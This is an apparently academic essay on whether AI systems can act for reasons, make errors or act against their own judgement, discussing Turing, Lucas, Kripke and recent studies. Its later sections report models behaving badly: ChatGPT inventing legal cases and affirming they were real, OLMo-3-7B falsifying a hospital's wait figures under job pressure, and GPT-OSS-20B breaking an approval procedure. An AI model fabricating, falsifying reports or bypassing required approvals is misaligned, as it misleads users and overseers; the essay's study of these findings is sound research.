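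Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models are not morally responsible agents. On his account, a responsible agent must be able to commit herself to what she does. This requires that her thoughts be meaningful to her, not just to people who interpret them, and that she be able to regard her actions as her own. Keshet thinks a model meets neither requirement. Sampling doesn't help, because it makes the output uncertain without making anyone its author. He doesn't think the problem is determinism, and says his view is consistent with compatibilism. A model that always output the most probable word would fail to be responsible for the same reasons.

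Keshet is right about the draw, but it is only the last step, after the model has arrived at the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. If we add to its instructions that the lift is out of order, the probability of the ramp should rise sharply. So if the model responds to reasons, it does so in setting the probabilities, and the randomness of the draw is no evidence that it doesn't. Keshet answers that statistical patterns govern this earlier process too, even in models that write out several lines of reasoning and select one. He also says that engineers use sampling only after training, but reinforcement learning commonly samples a model's answers during training and rewards the good ones. If the ramp turns out better, randomly drawing it once can make the model more likely to choose it next time, so the randomness can help the model learn even though it doesn't make the choice.

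Taken alone, the appeal to statistical patterns would also imply that people don't act for reasons, because we can describe everything in a person's brain in terms of cells and chemicals without mentioning her reasons. Searle himself insists that the same brain processes can have both a biological description and one that mentions their meaning. A statistical description of a network therefore doesn't rule out a description in terms of reasons. Keshet can still distinguish people from models, because he claims that people's thoughts have meaning for them. Most of his argument depends on that claim, and he would need to defend it whether or not models used sampling. The point about the random draw also applies to people, since random activity in a few neurons that sometimes changed someone's decision wouldn't make her any more or less its author.

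### Breaking a tie

The lift was clearly better than the ramp, so random variation could only make the robot's choices worse. When two options are equally good, an agent can have a real alternative without having an irrational one. In *Artificial Intelligence and Agency* (2024), Swanepoel and Corks argue that people can respond to such ties in a way that current AI can't.

The idea comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who imagines someone with equally strong reasons to become a trapeze artist or a philosopher. She could toss a coin, but this seems a poor way to choose a career. Chang thinks the person can instead commit herself to something about one option, such as her secret love of sequins, and thereby *make* it a reason for choosing the trapeze. Chang calls this a voluntarist reason, one that a person creates by an act of will when the reasons she already had don't settle the choice.

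Swanepoel and Corks compare this with groups of neural networks that vote on an answer. Suppose ten networks examine a photograph, and five vote for "dog" and five for "cat". Engineers have several ways to break the tie:

| Method | How it could break the tie |
|---|---|
| Logic | Choose the animal that appeared more often in training |
| Mathematics | Choose the animal whose networks are more confident |
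| Arbitrary rule | Follow the network with the lowest number |
| Randomness | Give each network a random number and follow the highest |

None of these methods creates a voluntarist reason. But the photograph is a poor test, because whether it shows a dog or a cat doesn't depend on what anyone wills. A person who decided it was a dog because she loved dogs would be irrational. The first two methods also involve looking for further evidence, so when they succeed, the options weren't really tied.

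Their other example, of a hiring manager with two equally strong applicants, is better. She decides to treat one applicant's membership of a debating club as her reason to hire him. Swanepoel and Corks consider this a full exercise of her agency, and reject a random choice because so much is at stake. The applicant she turns down might object that a lottery would have given them both the same chance, whereas she invented a criterion that favoured the other.

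A program could also do more than toss a coin after a tie. It could add a point for debating experience, save the new rule and apply it to later applicants. This would at least resemble a commitment, which someone who merely picks doesn't make. Swanepoel and Corks would probably reply that the program doesn't care about debating and has no sense of itself as "I". Their argument would then rest on the program's lack of care or self-awareness, which the tie only illustrates.

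Swanepoel and Corks leave determinism aside, so their argument doesn't depend on human choices having no sufficient causes. The manager's act of will presumably has causes in her brain, just as the program's new rule has causes in its code. But if rational agency strictly required the ability to will reasons, some people would be excluded. Someone who settled every tie by tossing a coin would miss something that Chang values, but she would still be a rational agent when her reasons favoured one side. Swanepoel and Corks call this ability one hallmark of agency among several, which is easier to accept.

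### Two explanations of one action

Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, counts behaviour as action if we can explain it both by its physical causes and by the agent's reasons for it. He rejects the idea that an agent's behaviour must escape ordinary causes. We can explain a hiccup only by its physical causes. If someone holds her breath to stop the hiccups, we can explain this by events in her nervous system and also by her belief that it might work. Her reason doesn't have to be good, as long as it is coherent enough to explain what she did.

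Hooker applies the same test to a household robot that hasn't washed the dishes. When its owner asks why, it says that rust is forming in its joints and that its mechanic has told it to avoid water. The owner may know the robot's program so well that, with enough time and computing power, she could deduce everything it does. Hooker thinks she can still regard it as an agent if she can regularly make sense of its behaviour through such reasons. Determinism doesn't rule out explaining behaviour by reasons, whether it is produced by a robot or a human brain.

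The robot might have a separate program that invents excuses. Hooker requires the owner to be rational in accepting the explanation, so she should check it. If the mechanic rustproofs the joints and the robot still leaves the dishes, rust was probably not the reason. People also give false accounts of their motives, and we detect these in much the same way.

Hooker concludes that unethical behaviour isn't action at all. He argues that someone who lies merely for convenience has incoherent reasons, since nobody would believe such lies if everyone told them, and that incoherent reasons can't explain behaviour. This is close to the opposite of Searle's view, because it denies that much of the irrational conduct Searle thinks must remain possible is action. It also faces the objection that Pauer-Studer raised against Korsgaard, since a careful fraudster plainly acts, and for reasons that anyone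 can understand. Hooker's claim about determinism doesn't depend on his conclusion about unethical behaviour, because a lie can have both causes in the liar's brain and a reason that explains it, even if the reason is a bad one.

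## Can a program make mistakes, or can it only break down?

If we can explain the same behaviour both by its causes and by reasons, a machine might make a mistake without malfunctioning. According to the error argument, a program cannot do this, because every failure of a program is either a malfunction or somebody else's error.

### Turing's two kinds of error

Alan Turing thought that people who say machines can't make mistakes confuse *errors of functioning* with *errors of conclusion* (*Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, 1950). An error of functioning happens when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from how its designers intended. Philosophers usually discuss abstract machines, which by definition can't make errors of functioning because they have no parts to break. Errors of conclusion become possible once we give the machine's output a meaning. For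 example, a machine that types the false statement "0 = 1" makes an error of conclusion even if every component is working.

Turing's less perverse example is a machine that draws general conclusions from particular cases, which must sometimes lead to false conclusions. Elsewhere in the paper, he remarks that most English children decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. A program given data only on English speakers could reach the same conclusion even if all its parts were working correctly.

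A defender of the error argument can accept all this. A railway timetable can also contain a false statement, and we blame the people who compiled it. Errors of conclusion therefore show that a machine's output can be wrong without a malfunction, but they don't show that the machine itself made the mistake. Unlike the timetable, however, Turing's machine reaches its conclusion from evidence, by a method that usually works.

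Turing also distinguished two things that the phrase "its own rules" could mean. *Rules of conduct* are precepts that someone can act on and be conscious of, such as "stop if you see red lights". *Laws of behaviour* are laws of nature applied to a body, such as the law that a man will squeak if you pinch him. Turing used the distinction against people who argued that humans can't be machines because no set of rules covers everything they do. It also matters to the error argument, because people can't break their laws of behaviour any more than programs can.

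### Are human mistakes malfunctions?

Turing had already linked mistakes with intelligence in a 1947 lecture in London, which was the first public lecture to mention computer intelligence, according to the University of Auckland's timeline *Alan Turing*. He had proved that no machine can correctly sort all mathematical formulae into provable and unprovable ones. A machine that attempts the task must sometimes give no answer or risk a wrong one. Turing thought it only fair to allow wrong answers, since mathematicians also make mistakes when they try new techniques. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* quotes him as saying that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". In *Intelligent Machinery A Heretical Theory*, a talk from about 1951 published in a journal in 1996, he called mathematicians' mistakes an unavoidable result of their power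 to find entirely new methods.

Such wrong answers would not be malfunctions, because they would come from a method that also finds right answers a more cautious method would miss. Similarly, the hospital robot's quick program picks the worse route on one trip in ten but saves time on every trip.

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), the philosopher J. R. Lucas used related results in logic to argue against mechanism, the view that minds are machines. Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true arithmetical statement unproved. Lucas claimed that whatever machine someone proposes as a model of the mind, a person can see the truth of a statement that the machine can't prove. If he is right, no machine could have all the cognitive abilities of a human being, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about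 Gödel’s Theorem* explains.

The argument requires the machine to be consistent. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system can prove any statement. People often contradict themselves, which suggests that they might be inconsistent machines. According to an abstract of *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas answers that human inconsistency resembles a machine's occasional malfunction, not its normal operation. A machine that was inconsistent in its normal operation would assert anything, whereas people are selective about what they assert.

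Critics doubt that human inconsistency is so superficial. *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, points out that even eminent logicians have believed inconsistent theories. A belief that someone has worked out carefully is hard to call a passing malfunction. The post adds that a machine can reject "1 + 1 = 3" just as a person can. An inconsistent machine would assert everything only if it used classical logic and drew every possible conclusion. A machine that takes a few steps at a time, like Duc's agent, might hold two conflicting beliefs for years without combining them.

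Krajewski (2020) endorses a more modest consequence of Gödel's theorems, that we can't prove our own consistency. Lucas (2003), in *Satan stultified*, accepts that his argument needs philosophical as well as mathematical premises. Copeland (2008), in *The Mathematical Objection*, quotes Gödel as allowing that there may be a theorem-proving machine equivalent to mathematical intuition, although nobody could prove that it was.

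Even if Lucas's comparison survives these replies, it causes trouble for the error argument. Suppose human contradictions are malfunctions, and malfunctions don't count as errors. Then people make no error when they contradict themselves, and by the error condition, norms of consistency don't apply to them. To avoid this result, a defender of the argument must either accept that some malfunctions are also errors or explain why a person's malfunctions count as errors when a machine's do not.

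### Which rule is the machine following?

To say that a machine has malfunctioned, we need to know what it should have done, and we can't learn that from its physical behaviour. Suppose the hospital robot's delivery counter shows 00 after 99. This is a mistake if the designers wanted a running total, but correct if they wanted only the last two digits. We could use a complete description of the circuits to predict the 00, but not to find out which of these the designers wanted.

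Finding a broken part doesn't settle whether a machine has gone wrong. A loose wire that makes a counter skip from 41 to 43 obeys the laws of physics just as an intact one does, and someone could deliberately build a counter that skips 42. We call the loose wire a fault only because we already think the counter should show 42.

A pupil's past answers fit addition, but they also fit countless other rules that agree with addition for all the numbers she has tried and differ for larger ones. We can't define the right answer as the one she would give, because she would sometimes get it wrong. The philosopher Saul Kripke drew this problem, which affects people as well as machines, from Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, applies it to machines, arguing that no fact about an isolated system determines what would count as continuing correctly,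 so a machine can produce the right sums without following the rule of addition.

Kripke's problem shows an ambiguity in the claim that a program can't break its own rules. If a machine's rules are whatever regularities its parts follow, it can't break them, but it can't malfunction either, because a loose wire follows them too. If its rules are the ones it ought to follow, it can break them, but we then have to explain what makes those rules the standard.

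Philosophers of computing call it *miscomputation* when a system computes something other than what it should. The cause may be a worn part, a programmer who typed "less than" instead of "at most", or an incorrect specification. The typing slip does not fit neatly into either of Turing's categories. If it makes the robot turn one door too early, no part is faulty, and the robot hasn't stated anything false.

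### One wrong delivery and five standards

Suppose a pharmacist writes "Ward 7" on a slip, without a bar across the 7. A delivery robot's network gives a probability of 0.55 that the figure is a 1 and 0.45 that it is a 7, so the robot takes the medicine to Ward 1. None of its parts is broken. Whether it has made an error depends on the standard we apply, which could come from at least five sources.

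| Source of the standard | What the robot should do | Verdict on the delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Program text | Carry out the code and the network's arithmetic | Correct |
| Designers' specification | Do what the designers promised | Wrong, unless they allowed for some misreadings |
| Function acquired in training | Do what the training rewarded | Wrong, if the training covered unbarred 7s |
| The robot's own judgement | Act on its own checks and conclusions | Wrong, if one of them conflicts with the delivery |
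| The community | Do what people can demand of whoever delivers medicine | Wrong, but people will hold the staff or engineers to account |

The error argument works best if the program text is the standard for correctness, because the robot could then fail only by breaking down. But this standard would also make every bug correct, since a program with a typo still does exactly what its text specifies. Programmers find bugs by comparing what the text makes a program do with what they wanted it to do. The standard fits a trained network even less well, because nobody wrote the network's numbers to express a rule.

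Engineers usually judge a program by its specification. If the designers promised that the robot would take every item to the ward on its slip, the wrong delivery reveals a design fault. For trained networks, though, designers may promise only a success rate. If the robot handles 400 slips a day and they promised it would read 99.5% of them correctly, it can misread two a day and still meet the specification. The patient on Ward 7 would still be without her medicine, and the nurses would be right to call the delivery a mistake.

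Training can supply a standard that nobody wrote down. Turing imagined a "child machine" that becomes less likely to repeat what it did just before a punishment signal and more likely to repeat what it did before a reward. If the robot's training rewarded correct deliveries, we could say that the function of its reading is to match the slip. Hofweber and colleagues made a similar claim about truth and language models. On this view, the misreading would be a failure of the network itself, even though its arithmetic was perfect. But Kripke's problem still applies. If every 7 in the training slips had a bar, the rewards fit "recognise 7s" and "recognise barred 7s" equally well, so they don't determine on their own whether the robot has failed.

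The robot may also apply a standard to itself. Suppose it scans the patient's wristband on Ward 1, finds that the name doesn't match, works out that it misread the slip, and goes to Ward 7. If it then starts asking for help with unbarred 7s, it has treated its earlier reading as a mistake. Copeland attributes to Turing the idea that a mind is equivalent to different machines at different stages of its development. A robot that learned in this way could carry out its program faultlessly at every stage and still later reject one of its own conclusions. It would be more clearly at fault by its own standard if it concluded that the medicine belonged on Ward 7 and took it to Ward 1 anyway.

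A defender of the error argument may object that the standard belongs to the engineers, because they built the wristband check. But other people also teach a nurse to check wristbands, and if she forgets, the mistake is hers.

Fenoglio thinks that what counts as correct is determined by a community's practices, in which people undertake commitments, challenge one another and answer for what they have done. The nurses can judge the delivery wrong, but the robot has made no commitment, so the hospital will demand an explanation from the engineers or the pharmacist. According to Fenoglio, a more capable robot would be no different, because taking part in these practices means holding a position in a community, not having an ability that a test could detect. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give machines that position.

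This is an attractive answer to Kripke, because a community can correct the pupil when she departs from addition. But it is less clear that every mistake needs a community, since a castaway counting her tins of food can get the total wrong with nobody there to correct her. Fenoglio could reply that the castaway learned to count from others, but then a machine that learned from people might inherit standards in the same way. Communities also use people's abilities to decide what position to give them. A hospital lets a trainee give injections once she has shown she can do it safely, so behaviour can at least be evidence that someone deserves the position.

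The wrong delivery has three possible explanations. If a cracked lens blurred the slip, the robot malfunctioned. If the network could not read unbarred 7s because nobody had trained it on them, the cause was a design fault. But if the network reads unbarred 7s correctly in almost every case, had a clear picture of this one, and still took it for a 1, the robot failed at something it can do. This third case is the best candidate for the robot's own error, because the robot failed by the standard that its training gave it and that it uses to correct itself.

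The designers may still share the blame, since they let the robot set off when it was only 55% sure. Similarly, a doctor can make a mistake that is partly her medical school's fault. The error argument depends on the assumption that an error can't be both the machine's and the designers', but nothing in the argument supports this.

Even if an error is the robot's own, it need not be an error of reasoning. A pocket calculator that rounds a figure badly also falls short of a standard, but nobody thinks it reasoned carelessly. Norms of reason presumably apply to the robot only if it can respond to them, not just satisfy or violate them.

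### Can an optimiser respond to norms?

In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) argues that systems based on optimisation can't respond to norms. Sarma's main example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 court case in which lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. When they asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it said that they were. Sarma holds that ChatGPT neither malfunctioned nor lied, because it produced the kind of text its training favoured. In Sarma's view, the lawyers made the error by treating an instrument as if it could give testimony.

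The argument behind this verdict has four steps:

1. A system that norms govern must treat some limits as absolute, and not weigh them against other goods.
2. It must also be able to stop when it is about to cross such a limit, whatever it would gain by continuing.
3. Training by reward puts all values on a single scale, and the resulting system always goes on to whatever scores highest.
4. So such a system can't be governed by norms.

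If accuracy is worth 100 points, for example, the system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction. Sarma adds that the power to stop can't depend on further reasoning. A system that reasons about whether its own reasoning is sound relies on the ability it is checking, so it would need a second monitor to check the first, a third to check the second, and so on. The stop has to work more like the pain that makes someone pull a hand away from a hot stove.

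The third step is the weakest. Optimisation produces a language model, but it doesn't follow that the finished model optimises anything. In ordinary use, the model produces text without calculating any reward. Sarma claims that maximisation determines every step inside such a system, but doesn't show this. Sarma also uses a similar distinction to exempt human beings. Evolution selected our ancestors for fitness, but we don't calculate fitness when we act; we act on dispositions that selection left us with. A trained network might likewise act on dispositions left by training, and Sarma gives no independent reason to treat the two cases differently.

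The demand for absolute limits also needs more support. Sarma argues that every physical system needs some monitor because it has limited resources and can go wrong. That doesn't show that norms must never give way. A nurse ought to arrive on time for her shift, but she should stop if she passes a serious accident. The norm of punctuality still applies to her, even though the need to help outweighs it. The regress of monitors isn't decisive either, because it shows only that a system can't guarantee that its own reasoning is sound, and people can't guarantee that theirs is.

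Even if absolute limits were necessary, the hospital robot could have one. Its software could first discard every option that would give medicine to a patient whose wristband didn't match, however high the option's score, and then compare the scores of the rest. Sarma regards such filters as external management of an optimiser. Sarma also argues that ranking one goal strictly above another still involves a threshold, at which the system stops pursuing the higher goal and turns to the lower. But a yes-or-no check has no such threshold. Sarma concedes that it is an open question whether a design that combines optimisation with other components can respond to norms, so the argument doesn't settle the case of a robot with a built-in check.

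Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, argues instead that a language model can violate an instruction while its code runs perfectly, because the instruction is not part of that code and the model has to read and interpret it. A lift, by contrast, is safe because of how engineers built it, not because it follows safety instructions. In Turing's terms, the network's arithmetic belongs with the laws of behaviour, and the instructions could serve as rules of conduct, although Turing required that one could be conscious of such rules.

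Sekatskaya also argues that current models already show some *weak reasons-responsiveness*, an idea from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. A weakly responsive agent has a mechanism that would, in at least one possible situation, recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise and act on it. Her evidence is that models have to balance being helpful, honest and harmless, much as a person must when a friend asks for an opinion on a mediocre novel. She thinks no exact algorithm could handle such conversations unless the model could track people's reasons. The network is itself an algorithm, so the more plausible claim is that nobody could replace its judgements with a short list of instructions.

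Suppose a nurse tells the robot that the figure on the slip is a 7, and the robot turns round. Sekatskaya could say that the robot responded to a reason, whereas Sarma would say that the nurse's words merely changed which action scored highest. If Hooker is right that one event can have both kinds of explanation, these descriptions don't conflict. Sekatskaya and Sarma still disagree about what responding to a norm requires. Sarma thinks a system either has the necessary capacity or lacks it, while Sekatskaya thinks agency comes in degrees.

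Sekatskaya's argument also has undefended premises. It assumes functionalism, the view that a state counts as mental because of its causal role, whatever it is made of. Philosophers who reject functionalism can accept all her evidence about what models do and still deny that the models recognise reasons. Weak responsiveness is also too easy to achieve without an account of what it is to recognise a reason. Even the hand-written planner and the thermostat would qualify, since the planner would take the ramp if the lift jammed often enough and the thermostat would leave the heating off in a warmer room.

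Sekatskaya then asks why a system that can respond to other people's reasons couldn't respond to its own. But a robot might turn round whenever a nurse corrects it and still have no reason of its own to deliver medicine, and she doesn't rule this out.

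## Do present AI systems act against their own judgement?

If a robot concludes that the medicine belongs on Ward 7 and then takes it to Ward 1, it fails by its own standard as well as the nurses'. In people, philosophers call this akrasia, or weakness of will. The strong reading of the error condition requires a rational agent to be capable of such practical errors. If some AI system already makes them while its program runs perfectly, then purely computational systems can meet even that requirement.

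### What would count as evidence

A system acts against its own judgement only if four things are true:

1. It judges option A to be better than option B.
2. It can do A.
3. It does B.
4. It still judges A to be better when it does B.

A smoker who has decided to stop meets all four conditions if she lights a cigarette while thinking that she shouldn't. If she first persuades herself that one more won't hurt, she has changed her mind, perhaps unreasonably, and isn't acting against her judgement.

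Suppose the robot that runs on a language model writes "take the ramp" and then calls the lift. This could be noise, with the random draw picking an unlikely word. If the engineers asked for the judgement in one message and the action in another, the change of prompt might have led the model to a different conclusion. The written judgement might have been only text, with no influence on what the robot did. Or the robot might lack a skill, such as knowing which command sends it up the ramp.

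We can test each of these explanations. Repeating the trial many times would show how much of the conflict is noise, and keeping the judgement and the action in one conversation would rule out a changed prompt. We could alter the judgement and see whether the action changes, to find out whether the judgement was only text. We could also check that the robot takes the ramp without difficulty when the lift is unavailable.

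### A failure within a mostly rational mind

A program that printed random verdicts and then acted at random would often do the opposite of what it had printed, but nobody would call it weak-willed. In *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, Davidson (2004) explains that only a mostly rational creature can be irrational. He calls irrationality "a failure within the house of reason" and distinguishes it from the merely nonrational, or arational. A review of his collection *Problems of Rationality* adds that, in his view, any rational being must share many of our beliefs and desires.

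Davidson gives the example of a man who throws a fallen branch off a path into a hedge. On his way home he worries that it may be sticking out, so he goes back and puts it on the path again, although he judges that, all things considered, the trip isn't worth making. His worry gives him a reason to go back. It also causes him to ignore his principle of doing what he judges best overall, but it isn't a reason to ignore that principle. Davidson thought that one mental state could cause another without being a reason for it only if the mind had partly independent divisions.

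So a single conflict between what an AI system says and does proves little. We first need evidence that the system's judgements usually make sense and usually guide what it does. *On Automated Agents' Rationality* (2013) found that automated agents showed the same irrationality as people, though to a lesser degree. This doesn't show that they acted against their own judgement, because a program can have a human bias without ever having judged that it should act differently.

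Browning and Theunissen (2026), in *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, ask how impressive language models can behave in ways that seem irrational. They compare this with a problem social scientists face when people in another culture do something that seems strange. The observers may have misunderstood the behaviour, it may be irrational, or it may need an explanation that does not involve reasons. Browning and Theunissen recommend the pragmatic approaches that social scientists developed for such cases, which allow for more than one kind of explanation.

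When a language model miscounts the letters in a word, the format of its input may explain the mistake better than any fault in reasoning, because the model receives text in chunks that often contain several letters. But if the model spells the word out, counts the letters correctly and then reports a different number, the format explains much less. One way to choose between the explanations is to test what fixes the mistake. If trivial rewording fixes it and giving the model good reasons doesn't, calling the mistake irrational doesn't help us predict it.

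### Falling short of the best answer

A model can also give bad answers because training taught it to value the wrong things. Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, try to separate this failure from irrationality. They call a model's reasoning irrational if it fails to get the best results by a given measure of value, even when that measure is the right one. Their *rational value risk* is the size of the shortfall:

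rational value risk = expected utility of rational reasoning − expected utility of the model's reasoning

Utility runs from 0 to 1. In mathematics and programming, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. In conversation, a judge compares the answer with one that people preferred, and gives 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The judge is either an outside model or the model that gave the answer. Qian and He usually sampled 64 answers to each prompt. Their main results were:

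| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Tülu-3-8B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.220 | 0.094 | 0.139 | 0.042 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 0.530 | 0.102 | 0.342 | 0.062 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.569 | 0.251 | 0.602 | 0.270 |
| 2025 mathematics contests (MathArena) | 0.997 | 0.913 | 0.992 | 0.885 |
| Conversation (UltraFeedback), outside judge | 0.221 | 0.208 | 0.215 | 0.122 |
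| Conversation (UltraFeedback), model as its own judge | 0.119 | 0.034 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Conversation (AlpacaEval), outside judge | 0.402 | 0.361 | 0.166 | 0.079 |
| Conversation (AlpacaEval), model as its own judge | 0.122 | 0.133 | 0.007 | −0.002 |

Newer models did better on the contests but still had large shortfalls of 0.510 for GPT-5.2, 0.431 for GPT-5.5 and 0.414 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Training a model to match people's preferences reduced the shortfall on easier tasks. On MATH, the shortfall of Tülu-3-8B was 0.724 after training on example answers, 0.361 after training on preferences, and 0.342 after further training that rewarded correct answers. On the contests, it stayed at about 0.99 throughout.

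These figures don't show that the models acted against their own judgement. In mathematics and programming, Qian and He assume that rational reasoning always scores 1, so the shortfall is the proportion of wrong answers. On this measure, a pupil who can't solve an olympiad problem would count as irrational even if she reasoned as well as she could. The conversational figures that use the model as its own judge come closer to showing a conflict, because some models rated other answers above their own. But those answers came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model used as a proxy for perfect rationality, and a small model may recognise a better answer without being able to write it.

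In another experiment, Qian and He had a model answer each question several times and took the most common answer. On MATH, going from 2 answers to 32 reduced Llama-3.1-8B's shortfall from 0.451 to 0.212, so many of its individual mistakes were on problems it could solve. But we have no sign that the model judged those answers wrong when it gave them, so noise is the simpler explanation.

Allowing longer reasoning also reduced the shortfall, but with diminishing returns. On GSM8K, Tülu-3-8B's shortfall fell from 0.858 with no reasoning to 0.152 with up to 256 tokens of reasoning, and only to 0.123 with up to 2,048.

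### Consistent and scattered errors

Taking the most common answer removes errors that vary from one attempt to the next, but not errors that a model makes every time. Statisticians separate the two by splitting error into bias and variance. Bias is the distance between a system's average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance of its answers from their own average. Together they make up the mean squared error:

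mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 8.

| The system's answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 and 10 in turn | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 and 10 in turn | 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

When the correct answer is 8, the system that always says 10 and the one that alternates between 6 and 10 have the same mean squared error, but only the first errs consistently. We could correct it by subtracting 2. Subtracting a fixed number from the second system's answers would make them less accurate overall, but averaging them would give 8.

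*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study how advanced AI is likely to fail. If a system competently pursued the wrong goal, its errors would come mostly from bias, while erratic behaviour would produce mostly variance. The researchers measured the share of error that comes from variance, usually from at least 30 answers to each question. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on software repairs and on questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities.

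Variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. This is partly because harder questions take longer. But when Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, variance still made up a larger share of the error in the longer ones, and accuracy differed little.

The effect of model size depended on the task. Variance made up a smaller share of larger Qwen3 models' error on easy questions, but on the hardest ones its share stayed the same or rose, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for sooner than how to pursue it steadily.

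Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But variance can make up a larger share of a system's error even as it falls. If bias² fell from 3 to 0.5 and variance from 1 to 0.5, variance's share would double from 25% to 50%, although the system would have become more accurate and less erratic. The tasks in the study also had clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues warn that if training rewarded the wrong thing, bias could come to dominate as models improved.

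Neither variance nor bias shows that a system acted against its own judgement. Variance is noise we need to rule out, and bias may come from a false belief that the system never doubts. The method could still help if we measured the system's actions against its own settled judgement instead of the right answer. Bias would then measure how consistently the system departed from what it thought best.

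### Knowing what to do and not doing it

Researchers call the difference between what a model concludes and what it does the *knowing-doing gap*. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this gap in Google's Gemma 2 models, using a game in which a player presses buttons that pay different amounts on average. The player has 50 presses to get the highest total, so she has to try enough buttons to find a good one, even if the first few pay fairly well.

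Before each press, the models wrote brief reasoning, which was correct 87% of the time. Even when it was correct, 64% of their presses were greedy, meaning that they chose the button that had given the best rewards so far. In games with ten buttons, the smallest model tried only four on average, and the two larger ones tried 6.5. Training the models on the rewards they earned narrowed the gap between their reasoning and their choices, but they still didn't explore as well as they could have.

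Noise is unlikely to explain so many choices in the same direction. The prompt didn't change between the reasoning and the choice either, since each model did both in a single reply. Writing the name of another button would have taken hardly any skill. But the reasoning may have been only text, because a model can repeat the standard advice about exploring without the advice affecting its choice. Schmied and colleagues' figures don't settle whether this happened. The models were also small and are now old.

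Many other studies compare the values that models state with the choices they make. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes several, including one by Gu and colleagues that compared models' stated principles with their forced choices between two options. A mismatch need not be irrational. Someone who values honesty may still think that a particular white lie is for the best, and she acts on her judgement if she tells it. To show that a model acts against its own judgement, we need its judgement about the same case in which it acts.

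A 2025 study by Strakhov and Claude compared judgement and action on the same dilemmas. Reblitz-Richardson reports that in 47.6% of 351 pairs of choices, from nine models, the model's action differed from what it said was right. But the study took only one answer of each kind and didn't measure how often a model would contradict itself if asked the same question twice. Suppose a model chooses between two options and picks the same one 70% of the time, both when judging and when acting. Two independent answers would differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) without any conflict between judgement and action.

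### Judging as an observer and acting under pressure

Reblitz-Richardson's own experiment controls for much of this noise. In one of the 248 scenarios, Dana works in a hospital where the average emergency wait is 38 minutes. The hospital will get a bonus if the figure is below 30, and her job depends on the bonus. She can report 38 minutes, adjust the records to show 29, or ask for more time. When asked which option Dana should choose, OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, consistently judged that she should report the true figure. But when it played Dana in a separate conversation, it falsified the figure in 20 of 32 attempts.

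If we score these 32 attempts against the model's own judgement, with 0 for an honest report and 1 for a false one, the average is 0.625. The squared bias is then about 0.39 and the variance about 0.23, so in this case the model's departure from its judgement was more consistent than scattered.

For a fuller test, Reblitz-Richardson selected 136 scenarios in which the model's judgement was stable and it broke the norm at least some of the time. In 19% of the scenarios that gave a clear result, the model usually took the option it had judged wrong. In matching scenarios without the pressure, such as the threat to Dana's job, the figure was 10%. With an explicit order to break the norm, it was 58%. The difference between 19% and 10% is only just detectable by this count, but it showed more clearly in a more sensitive measure based on the probabilities the model gave to each option. Reblitz-Richardson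 chose the scenarios partly for how the model acted, so we can't treat 19% as the model's general rate.

The model had also reasoned before judging but not before acting. Reblitz-Richardson removed this difference in a test with a larger set of 586 scenarios, which were not selected based on the model's actions. In this test, pressure widened the gap between acting and judging by only 1.8 percentage points of probability for OLMo-3 and 2.8 for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. It had no detectable effect on the gap in three other models, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. Tülu 3 and Llama-3.1-8B start from the same network and differ only in their later training, so the way language models learn from text does not inevitably produce the gap.

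Both affected models acted more in line with their own judgement when they first reasoned about what was at stake. Llama was then 30% as likely to break the norm as when it only restated the situation at similar length. OLMo-3 was 72% as likely, although the length limit usually cut its reasoning short. These violations look more like haste than weakness of will. Someone who signs a false report without thinking may regret it later, but she hasn't acted against a judgement she held when she signed.

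More reasoning didn't always make models treat other people more kindly. Reblitz-Richardson also had Claude and GPT models write scenarios in which following an approval procedure would let an absent person come to harm. GPT-OSS-20B broke the procedure to prevent the harm in 140 of 258 scenarios when it answered at once, but in only 65 after reasoning. When the judgement it gave separately clearly favoured one of the two answers, it was usually the answer given after reasoning. Bringing a model's actions closer to its judgement therefore makes the model more consistent but doesn't necessarily improve its behaviour.

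The experiment doesn't test the most important condition, that the model playing Dana still judged honesty to be better when it chose the false figure. The model judged Dana's choice in a separate conversation, and a judgement about what Dana should do isn't yet a judgement about what *I* should do, as Baker's case of the forgetful millionaire showed. Reblitz-Richardson offers a simpler explanation, that later training teaches a model to pursue whatever goal its prompt gives it. Only the model playing Dana is given her goal.

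### Could two parts of one system disagree?

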